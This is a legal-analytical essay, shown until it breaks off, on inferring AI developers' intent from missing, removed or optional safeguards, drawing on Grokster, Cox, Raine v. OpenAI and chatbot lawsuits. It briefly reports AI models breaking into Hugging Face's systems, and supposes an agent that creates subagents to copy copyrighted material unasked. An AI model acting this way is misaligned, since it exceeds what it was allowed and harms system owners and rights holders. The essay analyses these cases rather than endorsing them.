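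When a developer loosens a safeguard because it blocked too many legitimate requests, there should be a record of that reason, as there is for Anthropic's later change to Fable 5. In August 2026, the company loosened a filter against biological weapons, which could have looked like evidence of bad intent without the explanation it published. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company says it had launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users. It then rewrote the filter's rules with advice from experts, retrained the filter, and checked that it still generally caught dangerous requests. In its tests, the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85%. This is the company's own account, but it published the reason at the time of the change, before anyone had sued over it.

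### What each piece of evidence is worth

A critic can combine several pieces of evidence using likelihood ratios. A likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under its rival. To update a belief, the critic expresses it as odds and multiplies by the ratio.

If one companion chatbot firm in 20 knows of such a harm and accepts it, the starting odds that this firm did so are 1 to 19. All the numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has surveyed these firms to count the reckless ones.

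Suppose that 90% of firms that accept the harm lack a detector, and that 60% of other firms also lack one, for the innocent reasons above. The missing detector then has a likelihood ratio of 90 divided by 60, or 1.5. Next, suppose a court obtains a memo in which a manager rejects a cheap, working detector because it would reduce the time subscribers spend on the app. If 20% of firms that accept the harm have such a memo and 2% of other firms do, the memo's ratio is 10. Other firms might have such a memo because its author lacked authority, or thought that subscribers who talked about self-harm were only playing a role. Finally, suppose the firm also advertised to lonely teenagers, and that this evidence has a ratio of 4.

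| Evidence added | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| No detector | 1.5 | 1.5 to 19 | about 7% |
| Memo rejecting a detector | 10 | 15 to 19 | about 44% |
| Advertising to lonely teenagers | 4 | 60 to 19 | about 76% |

The missing detector barely changes the odds because so many innocent firms lack one too. If it were the only evidence, a dated report showing that the firm had tried a detector and found it useless would more than cancel it out. If such a report is a tenth as likely at a firm that accepts the harm as at one that doesn't, it would cut the probability that the firm accepted the harm from about 7% to below 1%. Searching the firm's files and finding no memo helps the firm much less. If 80% of firms that accept the harm have no such memo, compared with 98% of other firms, the probability falls only from about 7% to about 6%.

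We can multiply the ratios only if the items are independent under each explanation, meaning that once we assume the firm accepted the harm, or assume it didn't, finding one item doesn't change the probability of finding another. They probably aren't independent here, because the memo and the advertising could both come from a strategy of maximising engagement, which a firm might follow without anyone there having thought about injuries. After reading the memo, we might reasonably cut the ratio for the advertising from 4 to 1.5. The memo also implies that the detector is missing, so if we arrived at the memo's ratio of 10 by comparing firms in general, as above, counting the omission separately uses the same fact twice.

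With both corrections, the odds are 15 to 19 (the 15 is 10 times 1.5), and the final probability is about 44% instead of 76%. According to Choi, the usual standard of proof in a negligence case is a likelihood of more than 50%. Courts generally don't do this arithmetic, but if they did, the claimant would win at 76% and lose at 44%.

The starting estimate also matters a lot. Under the uncorrected calculation, someone who starts out thinking that only 1% of such firms accept the harm would end up about 38% confident that this firm does, while someone who starts at 20% would end up about 94% confident. Two people who agree about every document in the case can therefore still disagree about the firm because they started with different views of the industry.

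### How people misjudge intent and foresight

The reasoning so far depends on whoever assesses the evidence not being influenced by how bad the outcome was. Experiments suggest that people find this difficult.

In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe (2003) gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and wants as much profit as possible. The company goes ahead, and the environment suffers. The other story is nearly identical, but the programme helps the environment. Of the people who read about harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about help, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally.

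A second experiment produced a similar split among 42 people who were given a story about a lieutenant sending soldiers into or out of the line of fire. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame, but gave the helpful ones 1.4 for praise. Knobe suggested that this difference might explain the difference in judgements of intent.

Other researchers have repeated the finding, now known as the Knobe effect, on a much larger scale. *Many Labs 2* (Klein, Vianello and colleagues, 2018) included it among the well-known results it tested across many samples and settings. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, gives the effect size in that replication as 1.75, compared with 1.45 in the original. Psychologists usually call anything above 0.8 large. The catalogue lists a second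 successful replication from the same year.

But *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب*, a Persian-language study of 416 Iranian students, did not find the asymmetry in any of its 16 stories. Only 26 students read each story, but that should usually be enough to detect an effect as large as Knobe's. Many of the studies that did find the asymmetry reuse the chairman story or a close variant, so the effect may depend on the choice of story more than its fame suggests.

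Legal training doesn't seem to remove this tendency. *Mens rea ascription, expertise and outcome effects*, by Kneer and Bourgeois-Gironde, surveyed 32 French judges and found that their judgments of whether a side effect was intentional also depended on whether it was good or bad. The worse it was, the more willing they were to call it intentional.

Knobe's chairman knew of the harm and accepted it, so people who say so are right. The effect mainly threatens the fourth premise, that someone chose to do without the safeguard. If the detector was missing because the launch was rushed, a juror who has just heard about a death may be too quick to say the manager decided to leave it out. Later experimenters found a similar asymmetry when they asked people what the chairman had known, which would affect the third premise as well.

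Character can distort the same judgements. Strohmaier and Kneer, in *Are Bad People More Culpable?*, ran five experiments with 1,446 participants in total, who judged company directors responsible for a harmful side effect. Participants thought that morally bad directors had acted more intentionally, knowingly and recklessly than good ones, and legal professionals showed the same tendency. Unlike in the survey of French judges, the severity of the harm made little consistent difference. The effect of character is a reason to be suspicious of the ratio of 4 for advertising to lonely teenagers. Some of that number may reflect what can be inferred from the advertising about the firm's knowledge, and some may reflect plain dislike.

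*Sorting Guilty Minds*, a study of how ordinary people apply the *Model Penal Code*'s categories of mental state, found that most of the code's assumptions about their ability to do so were reasonably accurate. But a juror who can tell recklessness from purpose in principle may still misjudge a particular manager's state of mind after hearing how badly things turned out.

Hindsight mainly threatens the third premise, that the developer knew of the harm. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) had 76 Stanford undergraduates listen to a recording about a city that had built a drawbridge. A winter operator could prevent floods by raising the bridge if ice or debris jammed beneath it. Hiring one would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cause $1 million of damage, so it was worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood was above 10%. One group heard the evidence at a planning meeting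 and decided whether to hire the operator. The others heard almost the same evidence at a trial, after the city had decided not to hire an operator and a flood had damaged a bakery.

Six of the 25 students at the planning meeting (24%) chose to hire the operator, while 29 of the 51 at the trial (57%) held the city liable for not hiring one. The judge warned roughly half of the trial group about hindsight and asked them to imagine how events might have gone differently. This made almost no difference, as 56% of those students found the city liable, compared with 58% of the rest.

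The experiment has some limits, most of which Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge. The participants were students who decided alone, and nobody told them that the bakery had the burden of proof. That omission might have widened the gap. Students who found against the city estimated the flood risk at about 18% on average, hardly higher than the 16% average among those who had chosen in advance to hire the operator. Some may have first decided who should pay and then picked a probability to fit.

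In the chatbot case, hindsight could make an engineer's vague warning look like a clear prediction. It could also make the cost explanation seem worse than it was, because a juror who overestimates the risk will also overestimate the detector's value. The students had to decide only whether the city should have taken the precaution, but to prove recklessness, a claimant has to show that the manager was actually aware of the danger. A juror who has already exaggerated how obvious the danger was would make a second mistake by assuming that the manager must have seen it.

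Still, the law review article *Hindsight Evidence* argues that an outcome can be legitimate evidence about the decision that preceded it. Suppose the yearly flood risk was either 5% or 20%, and both seemed equally likely beforehand. A flood in the bridge's first winter is four times as probable at the higher figure, so it should move the odds to 4 to 1 in favour of 20%. The students at the trial were therefore justified in thinking the river more dangerous than the students at the planning meeting did. But the judge had asked them how probable a flood was given what the city knew when it made its decision, which could not have included a flood the following March.

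## Safeguards that were never built

When a developer has never built a safeguard, there is no earlier version of the product to compare with the current one, and there may have been no meeting where anyone decided against it. American courts have mostly faced this problem outside AI, in lawsuits over file-sharing programs, social networks, guns and internet connections. In each case, customers or other outsiders did the harm, and the claimant argued that the company had helped them, partly by failing to take some precaution. Lawyers call a company's responsibility for other people's wrongs secondary liability.

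### The missing filter in *Grokster*

Grokster and StreamCast gave away programs that let people copy files directly from each other's computers. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film studios, record companies and music publishers sued both for helping users infringe copyright. The claimants' statistician found that nearly 90% of the files available on one network were copyrighted. The defendants disputed that figure but conceded that most downloads were infringing. Because the programs used no central server, the defendants could not see who was copying what.

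The file-sharing companies relied on the Supreme Court's 1984 decision about Sony's Betamax video recorder. Sony knew that some buyers would use the machine to infringe copyright, but the court refused to hold it liable merely for selling a product with substantial lawful uses. File-sharing programs also had lawful uses, such as distributing Shakespeare's plays, and two lower courts accepted the comparison.

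The Supreme Court unanimously rejected it. In the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, Justice Souter explained that the Betamax rule stops courts from presuming a bad purpose from a product's design but lets a claimant prove one with other evidence. Under the inducement rule, a company that distributes a product "with the object of promoting its use to infringe copyright" is liable for the resulting infringement, whatever the product's lawful uses, if the company's words or other active steps show that object.

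Souter stressed three kinds of evidence. First, both companies had pursued the users of Napster, a music-sharing service in legal trouble for the same kind of copying. A StreamCast executive wrote of being ready to capture 32 million of them when Napster shut down. Second, neither company had tried to develop a filter or any other tool to reduce infringement. Third, both made their money by showing advertisements to users of their programs, so their income grew with the copying.

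The appeal court had treated the missing filter as irrelevant because the companies had no independent duty to police their users. Souter thought it could still be evidence of intent. A farmhand may have no duty to shut a neighbour's gate, but if he has told people he wants the neighbour's cattle on the road, the fact that he walked past the open gate helps to show that he meant it.

Souter limited this point in footnote 12. Without other evidence of intent, a court may not find a company liable "merely based on a failure to take affirmative steps to prevent infringement" if its product has substantial lawful uses. Otherwise the Betamax rule would protect hardly anybody, because a claimant can nearly always think of a precaution the maker didn't take. Souter also said that the advertising income alone would not have justified an inference of unlawful intent.

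The limit also makes sense as a rule about evidence, because many firms with no interest in piracy sell copying equipment without a copyright filter. A missing filter is stronger evidence of intent when a company has set out to attract people who want free music, because a working filter would block what it offers them.

Some of the evidence Souter grouped with the missing filter was stronger than a failure to build one. StreamCast had turned down another company's offer to help monitor infringement, and had blocked the internet addresses of outsiders it suspected of monitoring its network. Refusing the offer shows that somebody considered the safeguard, and blocking the addresses was an act rather than an omission. Grokster had done less, emailing warnings to some users after copyright holders complained but never cutting anyone off.

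The justices did not settle whether a filter would have worked. The claimants and companies that sold filters said adding one would be easy, while Grokster and several apparently disinterested computer scientists said it would be difficult and inefficient. Justice Breyer's concurrence cited this dispute as an example of a question that judges lack the technical ability to answer. He valued the Betamax rule partly because judges applying it often don't have to answer such questions. They lose that advantage when a claimant uses the missing filter to prove intent, although they could still ask the easier question of whether the company believed a filter would work.

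The court sent the case back without declaring anyone liable. Grokster settled, and in 2006 a trial judge found StreamCast liable for inducement.

### Social networks and guns

*Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023) began with an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub. The family of a man killed in the attack sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under an American statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who knowingly gives the attackers substantial help. The family alleged that the companies knew Islamic State was recruiting and raising money on their platforms and did too little to remove it.

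The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Justice Thomas wrote that aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in the wrong, and that the family was mainly complaining about a failure to act. The platforms had treated the Islamic State much as they treated everyone else, and the family had identified no duty that required them to do more. Thomas left room for a different result where such a duty exists, or where a company sells something so dangerous that supplying it to a terrorist group would itself amount to help. A claimant might argue that an AI model that can help design a biological weapon belongs in that last category, but the argument would be harder to make if people used the model mostly for ordinary tasks such as homework and spreadsheets.

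*Smith & Wesson v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025) concerned a safety feature nobody had built. Mexico sued American gun companies over weapons that reached its drug cartels through crooked dealers. A federal statute shields gun makers from most suits over other people's crimes, so Mexico had to allege that the companies had aided and abetted the dealers. Mexico complained, among other things, that the companies imposed too few controls on dealers and had not tried to make serial numbers that criminals couldn't remove.

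Justice Kagan, writing for a unanimous court, had little doubt that some illegal sales took place and that the manufacturers knew it, but that knowledge could not show that they had joined in the dealers' crimes. Neither could their failure to make serial numbers tamper-proof, which federal law did not require.

Both cases ended before the claimants could demand the companies' internal documents, the kind of evidence that was most damaging in *Grokster*. A claimant who starts with only a missing safeguard as evidence may therefore never learn why it was missing.

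### What *Cox* left of the inference

*Cox v. Sony*, which the Supreme Court decided in March 2026, brought these ideas back to copyright. Ochoa (2026) recounts the facts in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. Over two years, record companies sent the internet provider Cox more than 163,000 notices that its subscribers were sharing music illegally. Cox had a 13-step policy that began with polite requests and ended with closing the account. In those two years, it closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion.

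All nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to the infringement. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, said that a provider is liable on this basis only if it intended customers to use its service to infringe, and that knowledge of infringement alone is not enough. Under his opinion, a claimant can prove intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement through specific acts of encouragement or that the service is "tailored" to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial lawful use.

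For half a century, lower courts had also accepted claims that a defendant knew of infringement and materially contributed to it. In one version, from a 2007 case against Amazon, the operator of a computer system could be liable if it knew of specific infringing material and failed to take "simple measures" against it. A missing safeguard could be much of the claimant's evidence under that rule. *Cox* seems to have abolished the rule, although Ochoa cautions that this remains to be seen.

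The *Grokster* inference probably survives in a smaller role. Thomas relied on *Grokster* for the meaning of inducement and did not reject Souter's use of the missing filter. But the passages Ochoa quotes describe the *Grokster* defendants' marketing and business model, not their failure to filter. Thomas also quoted footnote 12 without its opening condition, "in the absence of other evidence of intent". A lower court could infer from this that missing safeguards no longer matter. The better reading is that a missing filter can still strengthen a claimant's proof of encouragement but can't replace it.

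Even a weak safeguard helped Cox in court. Thomas cited the company's warnings, suspensions and terminations as signs that it had discouraged infringement, even though it had closed few accounts. An AI developer might conclude from the decision that a filter that catches very little is still useful as a legal defense.

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but would have kept the ordinary law of aiding and abetting. That law requires an intent to help the wrongdoer succeed. A court can sometimes infer that intent if the defendant went ahead knowing that the wrong was certain or substantially certain to follow. She thought Cox lacked such knowledge. From three notices about one house, Cox could not have known which family member was copying music, or whether a neighbour had the wi-fi password. Some connections served a whole university residence or a smaller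 internet provider with thousands of customers.

An AI developer would find that defence harder to use, because a company that runs an image generator can usually see each request, the resulting picture and the account that asked for it. If a studio has complained in writing and one account has since asked for the studio's characters 200 times, the developer would struggle to claim that it doesn't know what the next request will be. On Sotomayor's approach, which only two justices took, continuing to serve that account without a filter could support an inference of intent.

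### Copyright suits against AI developers

Loeb & Loeb's *Concord Music Group, Inc. v. Anthropic PBC* (2025) describes a ruling from before *Cox* in which a safeguard counted against the company that built it. Music publishers allege that Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gives users copyrighted song lyrics. Anthropic argued that the publishers had not alleged that it knew of, or was wilfully blind to, any specific instance. The judge dismissed an earlier version of the claim in March 2025, but let the new one proceed in October because of the publishers' allegations about Anthropic's guardrails. A company that builds a filter for lyrics presumably knows that people ask for them, so a developer that had built nothing would have given the publishers less to support their claim.

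*Cox* should weaken that perverse incentive, because knowledge now proves much less. The decision has also led claimants to abandon claims. After OpenAI asked for judgment based on *Cox*, the New York Times and other claimants in the same group of cases dropped their contributory infringement claims against the company, according to the law firm McKool Smith. Williams reports in *AI Litigation Tracker* that some news publishers instead asked for permission to allege that Microsoft had tailored its systems to help OpenAI infringe. Microsoft objected that the publishers had the necessary information since 2024 and raised the theory too late.

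Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. have done better in their suit against MiniMax, the company behind the video generator Hailuo AI. They allege that Hailuo produces near-perfect copies of their characters on request. According to AI Law Wiki's *Disney Enterprises v MiniMax*, Disney also argues that MiniMax refused to filter those characters. MiniMax replied that it had not encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it, and that pictures made by Disney's own testers could not infringe Disney's copyright.

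In May 2026 the judge refused to dismiss the case. MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) quotes him as writing that the studios had plausibly alleged "widespread, intentional acts of direct and secondary infringement". Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) attributes the survival of the contributory claim to allegations that MiniMax advertised Hailuo with images of the studios' characters. Without the advertisements, the studios would have had a much weaker claim. If the case reaches trial, they can add the missing filter to the advertising evidence, as the claimants did in *Grokster*.

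Midjourney, which makes an image generator, is testing how far *Cox* protects a developer accused of less blatant promotion. In their *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025), Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney could stop copying their characters and already has tools to block violent or nude images. If true, the lack of a copyright filter would be stronger evidence of intent than having no filters at all, because it would show that the company knew how to build one. The omission could still be innocent, since nudity is easier to define than infringement and a picture of a famous character may be lawful parody.

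Midjourney asked for judgment in July 2026, arguing that the studios had not alleged any affirmative encouragement. The studios answered that their complaints contained many allegations showing an intent to facilitate infringement. Midjourney replied that these allegations were conclusory and that some concerned other people's conduct, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026).

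Feasibility has come up in the same litigation. The court rejected most of Midjourney's requests for information about the studios' own use of AI, but Shumaker's *AI Copyright Showdown* reports that the court allowed limited inquiry into technological safeguards, among other subjects. Evidence that the studios' own tools have reliable character filters would help prove that Midjourney could have had one, while evidence that they have none would let Midjourney question why it should be held to a higher standard.

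In a case against the chipmaker NVIDIA, writers allege that its toolkit for training language models included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing their books. NVIDIA answered that the toolkit was a general-purpose platform, comparable to Cox's internet service. The court let the contributory claim continue. Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox* explains that the court focused on the scripts rather than the whole toolkit. Claimants can therefore challenge a harmful feature that a developer added to an otherwise lawful product, but if their complaint is that a filter is missing, they can only challenge the general-purpose product itself, which *Cox* protects.

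Copyright holders also have two routes that don't depend on intent. They can argue that the developer itself made the infringing copy, as the studios do against both MiniMax and Midjourney. Or they can allege vicarious liability, which makes a company responsible if it profits from infringement while declining to use its right to stop or limit it. A missing filter is much more useful for a vicarious liability claim, because the claimant has to prove that the company declined to stop the infringement. *Cox* did not change that rule, but the record companies had already lost their vicarious liability claim on appeal because Cox's subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. An AI developer with flat-rate subscriptions would probably make the same argument, and the studios would have to show that people subscribed because they wanted the characters.

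### Design-defect law

None of this would help the companion chatbot's injured subscriber much. He wronged nobody when he hurt himself, so there was no wrongdoer for the firm to help. His lawyer would more naturally argue that the app was defective.

Under the American Law Institute's 1998 restatement of product liability law, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks of harm, and leaving out that alternative made the product not reasonably safe. The alternative here would be the same app with a self-harm detector. A court would consider how many injuries the detector would probably prevent, what it would cost and how much worse it would make the app for other users. The claimant would also have to show that the detector would have made a difference in his case, but not that the manager wanted him hurt or had even thought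 about detectors.

California goes further in the claimant's favour. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a man injured while operating a loader on sloping ground complained that it lacked a roll bar and outriggers, among other safety devices. The state's Supreme Court held that a claimant can win by showing that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. He can also win by showing that the design caused his injury, unless the maker proves that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Outsiders can often see that a safeguard is missing but not why, and this second test partly solves that problem because a maker that doesn't disclose its reasons is likely to lose.

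It is less clear that a chatbot counts as a product. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) notes that the restatement was written for tangible goods. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let a mother whose teenage son had died by suicide proceed with product liability claims against Character Technologies, a companion chatbot company. The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbot's words were protected speech. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design, such as the alleged lack of age checks, but not where they concerned the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

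### What a claimant gains and loses

Claimants want to prove inducement mainly because the developer can then no longer defend itself by pointing to its product's lawful uses. Damages can also be very large. Copyright law sets ordinary damages at between $750 and $30,000 for each work, and the jury in *Cox* awarded nearly $100,000 for each of about 10,000 works because it found the infringement wilful. But the claimant needs evidence of the developer's intent, most of which is in the developer's files, and *Taamneh* and *Smith & Wesson* make it easier for a judge to dismiss the case before the claimant can obtain those files.

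A design-defect claimant can build much more of his case from outside the company. He can buy a rival's app, test its detector and hire an expert to estimate what it would have cost to add one. But he has to prove that the alternative was feasible, which is the dispute Breyer hoped to keep away from judges. He also generally needs a physical injury or damaged property, so a film studio can't bring this kind of claim over copied characters. If a criminal used the product to hurt him, the developer will argue that the criminal's choice, not the design, was the real cause.

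Winning also proves less about the developer. A jury that finds the chatbot defective has decided that a detector was feasible and would have helped, but not that the manager knew of the danger or chose to accept it. To get punitive damages in California, the subscriber would need separate proof of malice. News reports may well say that the company "put profits before safety", a claim about motive that the jury never had to consider.

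For the same reason, winning on intent doesn't show that a developer's product was reasonably safe. The gun makers defeated Mexico's suit without having to prove that tamper-proof serial numbers were impractical.

### Comparing the alternatives to infer intent

A court could try to combine the two routes by using the safer alternative as evidence of the developer's state of mind. It would list the designs available at the time and consider what it could infer from the developer's choice among them. If the manager had two versions of the chatbot that were equally cheap, ready and pleasant to use, and she picked the one without a detector, her decision would be hard to explain unless she preferred what the detector would have prevented. That inference weakens as the advantages of the version she chose increase.

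This comparison usefully directs attention to what the developer gave up, and it would catch some cases that a search for incriminating emails would miss. But real alternatives are almost never equal in every other respect. A detector costs money, delays the launch a little and interrupts some people who are fine, and any one of these would explain leaving it out without a wish to harm anybody. It is therefore easier to use the comparison to show that the manager accepted a risk than to show that she wanted an injury. *Smith & Wesson* suggests that the comparison would rarely satisfy a court looking for participation in someone else's crime, even if the safer design was inexpensive.

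It also works only for alternatives that the developer knew about, so it could penalise diligence. A firm that carefully compared five designs would leave a claimant more evidence than a careless rival that compared none.

### Reading the safety architecture

Mukherjee and Chang discuss AI systems that take many steps on their own. In their main example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent, without being told to, creates other agents that copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user gave an innocent instruction, the developer can say that it sells a general-purpose tool, and no one can legally sue the agents.

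Mukherjee and Chang propose a framework called Operational Agency for weighing evidence after the harm has occurred. A court would examine three features of the system as stand-ins for what it would normally look for in a person: its pursuit of goals for intent, its ability to predict consequences for foresight, and its safety architecture for the standard of care. The court would then draw a graph of who and what influenced the harmful act, and use it to divide responsibility between the developer, any firm that modified the model, the business that deployed it and the user. Mukherjee and Chang want courts to focus on the people who shaped the system, without making the system a legal person.

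The framework is useful for assessing missing safeguards because it links safety architecture to care. An agent that can copy thousands of documents but has no check on whether it is allowed to looks carelessly designed, and a court can see that without internal emails. Developers could also use the framework in their own defence by showing that they had installed good controls and a customer had disabled them.

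But evidence of poor care supports a finding of negligence, and *Cox* requires intent. To prove intent from that evidence, a claimant would have to rely on the system's pursuit of goals, the riskiest of the three stand-ins. An agent may pursue a goal that its developers never wanted and tried to train out of it. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. That may reflect badly on the test environment, but it would be strange to treat the models' persistence as proof that OpenAI wanted a break-in.

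A design can also look more careful than it is. Cox's 13-step policy would have looked thorough in a diagram, but a court that judged safety by counting layers would have missed how seldom the company reached the last step. Courts would need to know how often each control operated and what it caught. If a safeguard was never built, they would still have to decide whether it was feasible, and they couldn't learn from the finished system's architecture whether the engineers ever considered it.

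## Safeguards that exist but are removed, off by default or sold as extras

A developer that built a safeguard but left it inactive can't easily argue that the safeguard wasn't feasible. Its existence also shows that somebody at the firm had thought about the danger. The dispute is then about why the safeguard wasn't working for the person who got hurt.

A developer may leave out a filter that ran well in a small trial because it would cost too much for two million subscribers, or because it suited an old model but fails on a new one. A safeguard can also be inactive by mistake. Boeing meant every 737 MAX to have an alert telling pilots that two sensors disagreed about the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, but the software activated it only on aircraft whose buyers had paid for a separate, optional indicator. Boeing said in May 2019 that its engineers had found the error in 2017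 and left the repair for a later software update. It also said that senior leaders heard of the error only after the first fatal crash. On that account, the alert became a paid extra by mistake, but the delay in fixing it was deliberate.

### The self-harm rules in *Raine v. OpenAI*

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They alleged that the chatbot had guided him towards a method and offered to help write a suicide note, according to Insurance Journal (2025). In October, the *First Amended Complaint* from their lawyers, Edelson PC, added the allegation that OpenAI had twice weakened its rules on self-harm before he died.

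The parents start with guidelines from July 2022, which called for a refusal such as "I can't answer that" when users requested certain kinds of content, including self-harm. On May 8, 2024, five days before it released GPT-4o, the model Adam used, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, a public rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to let people in distress feel heard, encourage them to seek support, give them crisis resources where applicable, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 OpenAI revised the Model Spec, removing self-harm from the list of disallowed content and placing the rules on it under a heading about taking extra care in risky situations.

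The parents allege that OpenAI made these changes to keep people using the product. They also allege that OpenAI could have stepped in, since ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text and OpenAI's systems could look for signs of crisis across a whole conversation.

The parents' lawyers announced the amendment in *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), a one-page news alert, as a change of theory "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". Ostrovsky (2025) reported in *TIME* that the change could raise the damages. But "intentional" applies more naturally to the rules, which somebody at OpenAI certainly rewrote on purpose, than to the death. The parents allege that OpenAI was pursuing engagement and accepted the danger to users like Adam. Under California's punitive damages law, that is conscious disregard. Their claims, which include defective design, negligence and wrongful death,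 don't require proof that anyone at OpenAI wanted him to come to harm.

The lawyers also cite figures from Adam's account showing that the share of his messages containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% in January 2025 to 17% in April, when he was also sending many more messages. A looser rule or an illness that was getting worse anyway could have caused some of that increase, and one person's chat history isn't enough to separate the two effects.

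### Whether OpenAI removed the rule or replaced it

The parents read the old rule as prohibiting any discussion of suicide, but OpenAI has some grounds to dispute that. The rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. A request for a method seems to fall within that, but a teenager who writes that life is meaningless hasn't obviously requested such content.

The later rules also kept more protection than the news alert suggests. In the alert, the lawyers wrote that OpenAI had downgraded its ban on encouraging self-harm to an instruction to take care. But OpenAI's *Model Spec* (February 2025) still states that the assistant "must not encourage or enable self-harm". In the document's sample answer to a question about suicide methods, the assistant refuses, expresses sympathy and gives a crisis line number. The amended complaint acknowledges the ban but argues that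 it was useless when combined with an order to keep talking.

The replacement is defensible. A person in crisis who receives only "I can't answer that" gets no sympathy or helpline number, and may not try again. The 2025 rulebook lists saying "I'm uncomfortable" and changing the subject as a bad answer. But staying in the conversation also keeps people on the app, so a similar rule could come from concern about suicide or concern about usage figures. The parents' case on this point rests heavily on published rules and their timing. To determine which concern mattered, a court would need the drafts, any advice from clinicians, and whatever the people who approved the change had read about engagement.

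A different explanation is that the safeguard was in place but failed. On the day the parents sued, OpenAI wrote in a post that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. The parents also cite test results that OpenAI released with a later model, in which GPT-4o scored 100% on refusing self-harm instructions when testers asked a single question but 73.5% in longer conversations. If that weakness explains ChatGPT's replies to Adam, those replies violated a rule that was still in force.

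The parents call this explanation a distraction, because ChatGPT often gave Adam no warning even in a first exchange. The explanation could also help their case. If OpenAI knew about the weakness before April 2025 and kept selling the product unchanged, the parents would have evidence of knowledge that doesn't depend on the rule change.

OpenAI answered the suit in November 2025. According to Insurance Journal, the company called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. It also said he had told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts began years before he used it and that people around him had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" and accused the company of finding fault with everyone else, including Adam. OpenAI's *Our approach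 to mental health-related litigation* (2025) said the original complaint had quoted selectively from chats that needed more context.

Little of this concerns why OpenAI changed the rules. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* reports that when the amended complaint appeared, the company declined to discuss the complaint's specifics and said that it continually refines its systems to improve safety. The hundred referrals are a good answer to the charge that Adam had no protection, but they don't explain why ChatGPT responded as it did between those referrals.

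The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) lists the case among the ChatGPT cases in a single proceeding. A San Francisco judge approved the claimants' team of lead lawyers for that proceeding in August 2026, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that four more private suits followed in October and that the group behind them expects them to join the proceeding.

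Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026, the first state to do so. It alleges that they ignored safety warnings from inside and outside the company, prioritized speed to market and concealed the risks, as Fischer reported in *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman*. The state cites two shootings in which the alleged gunmen reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning. OpenAI replied that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support, and that it works continuously to strengthen its safeguards. If Florida can produce the warnings and show who read them, they will be better evidence of what OpenAI knew than a change in a public rulebook. Eight more states brought similar suits in October.

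### Why removal usually says more

Suppose the companion chatbot once had a self-harm detector and the manager removed it. The firm can no longer say that nobody thought of one. Someone had to change the code and someone probably had to approve the change, so there should be a record of who did it and when. The firm also has figures from the months when the detector was running. If it was putting 300 subscribers a month in touch with a helpline, the manager knew roughly how many people would lose that help.

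The same figures could clear her if they show that nearly all the alerts were false and that the few subscribers in real danger closed the message without reading it. She may also have replaced the detector with something she thought was better, as Anthropic did when it rewrote its biology filter in 2026. Removal is strong evidence that the firm knew about the safeguard and chose to do without it, but other evidence is needed to show why.

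The events just before a removal are often the best clue to the developer's motive. Removing a detector after a report on false alarms suggests the developer was responding to its errors, while removing it after a report on falling subscriber hours suggests a commercial motive. The timing in *Raine* is harder to interpret because a company about to launch a new model is under commercial pressure, but a launch is also an ordinary time to publish a new rulebook.

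Treating every removal as damning would also give firms a reason not to experiment with safeguards, since they would expect to be punished for withdrawing one. Courts could reduce that problem by giving credit to a firm that announced a safeguard as experimental, with an end date and a test for whether to continue it.

### When the seller leaves the choice to the buyer

Customers sometimes decline safeguards that manufacturers sell as extras. New York's highest court considered such a case in *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999). A school bus backed into Concetta Scarangella, a driver, in her employer's yard. The manufacturer had offered an alarm that sounded automatically in reverse, but the bus company had declined it, partly because the yard was in a residential area and the alarms were loud.

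The court ruled for the manufacturer. It held that a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety device if three conditions hold:

1. The buyer is "thoroughly knowledgeable regarding the product and its use" and actually knows that the device is available.
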